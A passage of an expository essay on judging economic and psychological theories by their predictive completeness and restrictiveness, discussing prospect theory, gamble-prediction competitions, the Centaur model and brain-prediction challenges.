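|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

The lookup table contains no theory. For each lottery, it predicts the average of other people's answers. With about 180 answers per lottery, this is close to the best possible prediction from the prizes and the probability alone. The remaining error comes from people giving different answers to the same question.

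Prospect theory removes 35 per cent of the naive rule's error, and the lookup table removes only 37 per cent. A better formula using the same three facts about a lottery could therefore hardly improve on prospect theory. To predict much better, researchers would have to use other information, such as how each person had valued other lotteries.

Expected utility is the older theory that people misjudge money but not probabilities. Its low score may be partly unfair, because the formula Fudenberg and colleagues print for it gives a utility, and they do not mention converting that utility back into money by raising it to the power 1/α. If their calculations also left out that step, any value of α that made the theory predict caution about lotteries would also have made it predict that people undervalue certain payments.

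Accuracy alone can give a misleading impression of a theory, which completeness can correct. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a theory of how people play an unfamiliar game, in which some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to a random opponent, and others reason further ahead. The theory was about two-thirds complete in two sets of games, although it predicted the wrong action 49 per cent of the time in the first and only 44 per cent in the second. The lookup table also made fewer errors in the second set, 34 per cent compared with 41 per cent in the first. In a third set, where one action was by far the best reply to a random opponent, the theory was 97 per cent complete.

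So a completeness score applies to a theory on a particular set of tasks, and depends on the information allowed. When people tried to make up sequences of coin tosses that looked random, the best theory of their mistakes was only 24 per cent complete. The first seven tosses therefore contain much information about the eighth that no tested theory uses.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several studies have found economic models nearly complete for their data. A lookup table is a reliable benchmark only when researchers have many observations of each distinct case, which is rare outside experiments. In a survey with thousands of questions, for example, hardly any two people give the same answers to all of them. Researchers then have to use the best machine-learning model as the benchmark instead. That model may predict less accurately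 than is possible, which would make the theory look more complete than it is.

### Whether the theory could have fitted anything

A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, check for this by fitting the theory to imaginary people. They generate random patterns of answers that respect a few basic rules. For lotteries, each value has to lie between the two prizes, and improving a prize or its probability must never make a lottery worth less. For each pattern they calculate

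discrepancy = error of the theory's best fit / error of the naive rule

The theory's restrictiveness is its average discrepancy over all the random patterns, so a restrictive theory fits most of them badly. Completeness is 1 minus the theory's discrepancy on real data, which makes the two measures easy to compare.

Prospect theory has a restrictiveness of only 0.29 for the 25 lotteries over gains, which means that it is on average 71 per cent complete when applied to the behaviour of hypothetical people. The table compares it with simpler versions that fix some of the three parameters at 1.

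| Parameters estimated from the data | Completeness, real people | Average completeness, random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| α, γ and δ | 95% | 71% |
| γ and δ (probabilities only) | 91% | 51% |
| α and γ | 84% | 57% |
| α (expected utility) | 18% | 19% |

Fixing α reduces the theory's fit by 4 percentage points for real people and 20 for random patterns. The parameter mostly helps the theory fit behaviour that people don't show, so Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the weighting of probabilities is the more useful part of the theory. Expected utility fits real people no better than random patterns. However, the formula again gives a utility without converting it into money, which may put α at a disadvantage in both comparisons.

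AIC and cross-validation would not have revealed this flexibility. AIC counts parameters, and prospect theory has only three. Cross-validation penalises flexibility only when it leads to overfitting, and overfitting matters less as the data grow. Restrictiveness is closer to Popper's demand for risky predictions, because it measures how badly a theory would have done if people had behaved differently.

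The measure depends on how researchers draw the random patterns. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly changed the distribution, the restrictiveness of prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. That range is wider than the gap between some of the versions in the table, though they consider their finding robust. For lotteries with three outcomes, the theory was more restrictive, at 0.50.

Both measures judge a theory using the parameter values that best fit the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes instead averaging a theory's error over a range of parameter values, weighted by how plausible each value is. This lowers a theory's score only slightly if the theory restricts its parameters to a narrow range near the best values, and more if it allows a wide range.

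### A competition to predict choices between gambles

Harder tests have shown that much remains to be learned about risky choice, even if prospect theory is 95 per cent complete. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict how often people would choose one gamble over another. Entrants could use data on 210 pairs of gambles, and the organisers judged them on 60 new pairs. In some problems people learned the results of earlier choices, and some problems had unknown probabilities.

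The organisers expressed accuracy as an equivalent number of observations. A score of 10 means that a model predicts the next person's choice as well as the average choice of about 10 other people does.

The winner among the 20 submitted models scored 23.7. It was a machine-learning algorithm that used the predictions of a psychological theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) and 13 features based on the theory's assumptions. BEAST assumes that people respond to the average payouts of the gambles but also imagine possible outcomes, and that they tend to avoid the option they are more likely to regret. The runner-up, which was based heavily on BEAST and used no machine learning, scored 22.7, not significantly lower than the winner. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with a score of 15.2.

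Plonsky and colleagues then compared theories on the sort of problem prospect theory was designed for, with stated probabilities and no feedback. BEAST scored 15.2 on 48 new problems, and the better of two versions of prospect theory scored 7.2. BEAST had the advantage of more training data, including choices with feedback. Even so, the result led Plonsky and colleagues to question whether people understand and believe the description of a gamble, as most classical theories assume.

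The 95 per cent and the 7.2 are compatible because they come from different tasks. In the Zurich experiment, people put a price on one simple lottery at a time. In the competition, people chose between two gambles, some designed to produce well-known anomalies.

### Testing whole classes of theory

With only 210 problems to learn from, an algorithm without a theory may do badly just because it has too little data. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They used the data to test assumptions that many theories share.

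Expected utility, for example, implies that the value of gamble A is

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ

where xᵢ is a possible payoff, pᵢ is its probability and u is some function that turns money into utility. Economists have proposed many formulas for u. Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network to find the u that predicted choices best, without specifying a formula. If even this version predicts worse than a less constrained model, the fault probably lies in the equation for V(A), whatever formula an economist might choose for u.

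They then relaxed the assumptions step by step. The accuracy figures show how often each model picked the gamble most people chose, on problems not used to fit it.

| What the model assumes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People may misjudge money, but not probabilities (expected utility) | 81.41% |
| People may misjudge both (prospect theory) | 82.33% |
| People switch between a few such rules, depending on the problem | 84.15% |
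| Nothing beyond the stated payoffs and probabilities | 84.81% |

The largest improvement in prediction came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble independently of the other. The worse predictions made under that assumption count against it as an explanation, because the more general model could have learned to ignore the other gamble, and had enough data to do so, if that had predicted better.

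The unconstrained network was hard to interpret, so Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems on which it most outperformed the classical theories. Many of them involved a gamble that was worse than the other in every outcome, or a choice between likely losses and high uncertainty. These problems led them to the model in the third row, which combines two utility functions, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two ways of weighting probabilities, in a mix that depends on the pair of gambles. It predicted choices on new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data. The network helped the researchers find where the classical theories failed, but they had to supply the hypothesis themselves.

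The amount of data also changed the ranking of established theories. Cumulative prospect theory did better than original prospect theory on data sets the size of those in earlier experiments, but slightly worse on larger ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets may have kept psychological theories simple.

### Differences between the laboratory and the internet

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) asked whether the results applied to other people in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. Peterson and colleagues had recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Thomas and colleagues trained networks on those participants' choices and on a smaller set of choices from laboratories in Israel, then tested each network on both. The figures are average squared errors, multiplied by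 100, on problems not used to train the network.

| Network trained on | Laboratory choices | Online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Each network did much worse on the other data set. The online participants split more evenly between the two gambles, even when one was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some were guessing and that the rest chose less consistently. Adding guessing and random variation to the network trained on the laboratory data reduced its error on the online choices from 2.77 to 1.53. The researchers estimate that such noise accounts for more than half of the discrepancy between the data sets.

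This offers another explanation for part of what Peterson and colleagues found. The cases where the unconstrained network did better than the theories included choices in which one gamble was worse than the other in every outcome. The network may have gained some of that advantage by learning how often people on the website clicked without thinking. Cross-validation could not reveal this, because people in the test data also clicked without thinking.

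The final version of the competition paper, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), adds evidence that theory is useful even when data are plentiful. Plonsky and colleagues report that their combination of BEAST and machine learning predicted more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted well in experimental settings it had not been trained on, and it helped them improve BEAST itself. Peterson and colleagues (2021) could still be right that classical theories lose to networks when data are abundant, because the most accurate model here combined theory with machine learning.

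### Centaur

Risky choice is one small part of psychology. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a single model meant to predict behaviour in many kinds of experiment. They further trained Llama, a language model made by Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, in which more than 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur had to predict a participant's next choice from the instructions and what that participant had done so far.

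Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than existing cognitive models did in almost every experiment. It also did well when Binz and colleagues changed a task's story or structure, or gave it a new kind of task. Its internal activity predicted people's brain activity more accurately after the training than before.

Binz and colleagues hope that Centaur will help produce theories, and they demonstrated one way it could. In one experiment, people chose between two products based on experts' ratings. The researchers had another language model propose a rule that people might be following, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. These choices were evidently predictable, so they pointed to something the rule had missed, whereas a full list of the rule's errors would also include many choices that nobody could have predicted.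 The revised rule combined two strategies that the first version had applied one after the other, and it fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied with *Centaur: A model without a theory*, which tested Centaur on tasks that reveal well-known human limits. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could recall 256. A theory of memory should explain why people forget, and a system that doesn't forget in the same circumstances can't be using the same mechanism.

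Other critics questioned what the predictions depend on. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. A participant who understood the order would have obeyed it, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices. It may therefore have relied more on patterns in the answers than on the task. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues pointed out that predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating a person. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, and a model can use that pattern without capturing the reasons for the person's choices. When Centaur generated whole sequences of choices itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

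Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. The digit test is strong evidence against treating Centaur as a model of how the mind works, but it matters less if researchers use Centaur only to estimate how predictable choices are. The other two criticisms affect that use as well. If Centaur predicts better than a cognitive model partly by using people's tendency to repeat themselves, the gap in performance overstates what the cognitive model has missed about the task.

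### Networks that predict brain activity

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about networks that predict how the brain responds to pictures, sounds and language. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) invited researchers to predict brain scans of four people watching films and television. The data include almost 80 hours of scans per person. Entrants trained their models on six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films, then predicted the activity of 1,000 brain regions during the seventh season.

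The organisers chose the winners by a harder test, in which the models had to predict responses to films of an undisclosed kind. The predictions of the organisers' own simple baseline model had an average correlation of 0.20 with the recorded activity for the new season of *Friends*, but only 0.09 for the unfamiliar films. To judge how complete the model is, researchers would also need to know how much of the recorded activity is noise, which they could estimate by showing people the same film more than once.

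Gifford and colleagues accept that a more accurate model does not necessarily explain the brain any better, but they describe three ways it can help. Researchers can use predictions to decide between competing theories. They can compare accurate models with less accurate ones to see which features matter, such as a network's design or what it was trained on. They can also cheaply run thousands of experiments on a model and repeat the most interesting ones on people.

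The last of these is the most persuasive, because the experiment on people tests the idea whether or not the network resembles a brain. Comparing models is less reliable, because accurate networks usually differ from inaccurate ones in several ways at once, and only a controlled comparison can show which difference explains their accuracy.

Bowers argued against relying on such predictions before Centaur existed. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, he and his colleagues argue that the data sets used to rank networks do not test which features of an image produce the good predictions. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture go together, so a network that recognises cats by their fur can predict the activity of a brain that recognises them by their outline. Experimenters separated the two by putting elephant skin texture on a picture of a cat. People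 mostly saw a cat, while standard networks tended to classify it as an elephant.

Bowers and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge models by experiments that vary one feature at a time, and they argue that networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments in psychology. Gifford and colleagues' harder test only partly answers this objection. New films may contain unfamiliar scenes, but the cats in them still have both the shape and the fur of cats, so the test doesn't show which of these features a model relies on.

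### What an explanation adds to a forecast

Completeness compares a theory with a benchmark. Another approach is to give a forecaster an explanation and see whether the forecasts improve. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, did this with explanations written by AI systems. The experiments were changes to machine-learning models, such as using a more detailed description of each molecule to predict whether it is toxic. Before each result was known, a language model forecast it under three conditions:

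| Condition | What the forecaster received |
|---|---|
| Description | The data so far and the planned change |
| Matched | The same, plus an explanation of what the change should do |
| Borrowed | The same, plus an explanation written for another case |

An explanation's predictive credit is how much it reduces the forecaster's error. If an explanation of the case being predicted helps but one borrowed from another case does not, the benefit must come from case-specific information in the explanation.

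Ning and colleagues examined 336 cases across three studies and could not confirm that the explanations made forecasts more accurate. In the toxicity study, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the matched explanation and 0.0202 with the borrowed one. The borrowed explanations concerned the same change to the same kind of model, so it is not surprising that they did as well as the matched ones. It is more informative that neither did noticeably better than the description alone.

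In the toxicity study, the explanations made the forecasts more consistent but not more accurate. The forecaster's two separate forecasts of the same result differed by 64.5 per cent less with a matched explanation and 59.1 per cent less with a borrowed one. The largest study, which covered 24 other prediction tasks, found no such gain in consistency. Its paired forecasts differed by 0.0130 on average with a matched explanation and 0.0100 with the description alone.

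Ning and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a useful explanation. In 40 further cases they gave the forecaster a mechanism that they had written themselves and knew to be at work, and the average error fell by 2.60 percentage points. So the forecaster could use a good explanation. The results don't bear directly on theories of the mind, but psychologists could test a theory in the same way by asking forecasters to predict the results of new experiments, both with and without the theory.

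The gambling competition provides a rough version of that test. Adding BEAST's predictions to a machine-learning algorithm made it more accurate, so the theory contains information that the algorithm had not found in 210 problems. But Plonsky and colleagues note that, for the type of algorithm they used, BEAST's predictions would have been just as useful if every one had been reversed, so that 80 per cent became 20 per cent. The algorithm would simply learn that higher predictions go with lower outcomes. A theory can therefore improve a forecast even if it is wrong about the direction of every effect.

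### Complete theories with the wrong causes

In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), Jake Hofman and colleagues sort research by whether it concentrates on particular causes or on predicting outcomes, and by whether its conclusions are meant to hold when conditions change.

| | Conditions stay the same | Conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on particular features or causes | Descriptive modelling | Explanatory modelling |
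| Focus on predicting outcomes | Predictive modelling | Integrative modelling |

Hofman and colleagues think social scientists do too little integrative modelling, which tries to predict outcomes in situations nobody has yet observed, including the results of interventions. Measuring completeness on held-out answers counts as predictive modelling. Tests on other people, films or tasks come closer to integrative modelling, as do Ning and colleagues' forecasts of planned changes.

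However, the column for changed conditions covers both new people or places and interventions. A model may continue to work for new people or in a new place but still be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose the harm theory, that tutoring lowers scores by 7 points, exactly predicts the average scores in the made-up school of 100 pupils, which are 59 with tutoring and 66 without. No prediction based only on a pupil's hours of tutoring can do better, so the theory is 100 per cent complete. It is also very restrictive, since it allows only one result.

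Suppose someone knew the true effect, a gain of 5 points, and predicted 65 for tutored pupils and 60 for the others. They would predict much less accurately than a naive rule that gives everyone the overall average of 62.5, and the completeness of the correct theory would be about −194 per cent.

The gambling experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the prizes and probabilities. Nothing about the participants can influence the lottery, so a rule that predicts their answers also predicts how those answers would change if someone changed the prizes. Prospect theory's 95 per cent is therefore good evidence about the effects of prizes and probabilities, at least for similar lotteries.

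A theory's success at predicting choices is much weaker evidence about what happens in people's minds than about how they behave. Someone who accepts 14 francs instead of an even chance of winning 40 may be giving the probability too little weight, as prospect theory assumes, or may be imagining a few outcomes and dwelling on the bad ones. If both processes lead to the same choices, theories based on them will predict the choices equally well. To separate them, psychologists need situations where the theories predict different behaviour, or other evidence such as how long people take to decide.

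The same difficulty arises in physics. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the orbits accurately, but the researchers did not find Newton's laws in what the models had learned. They could recognise this failure because they already knew the laws. Psychologists who examine an accurate model of human choice have no known answer to compare it with.
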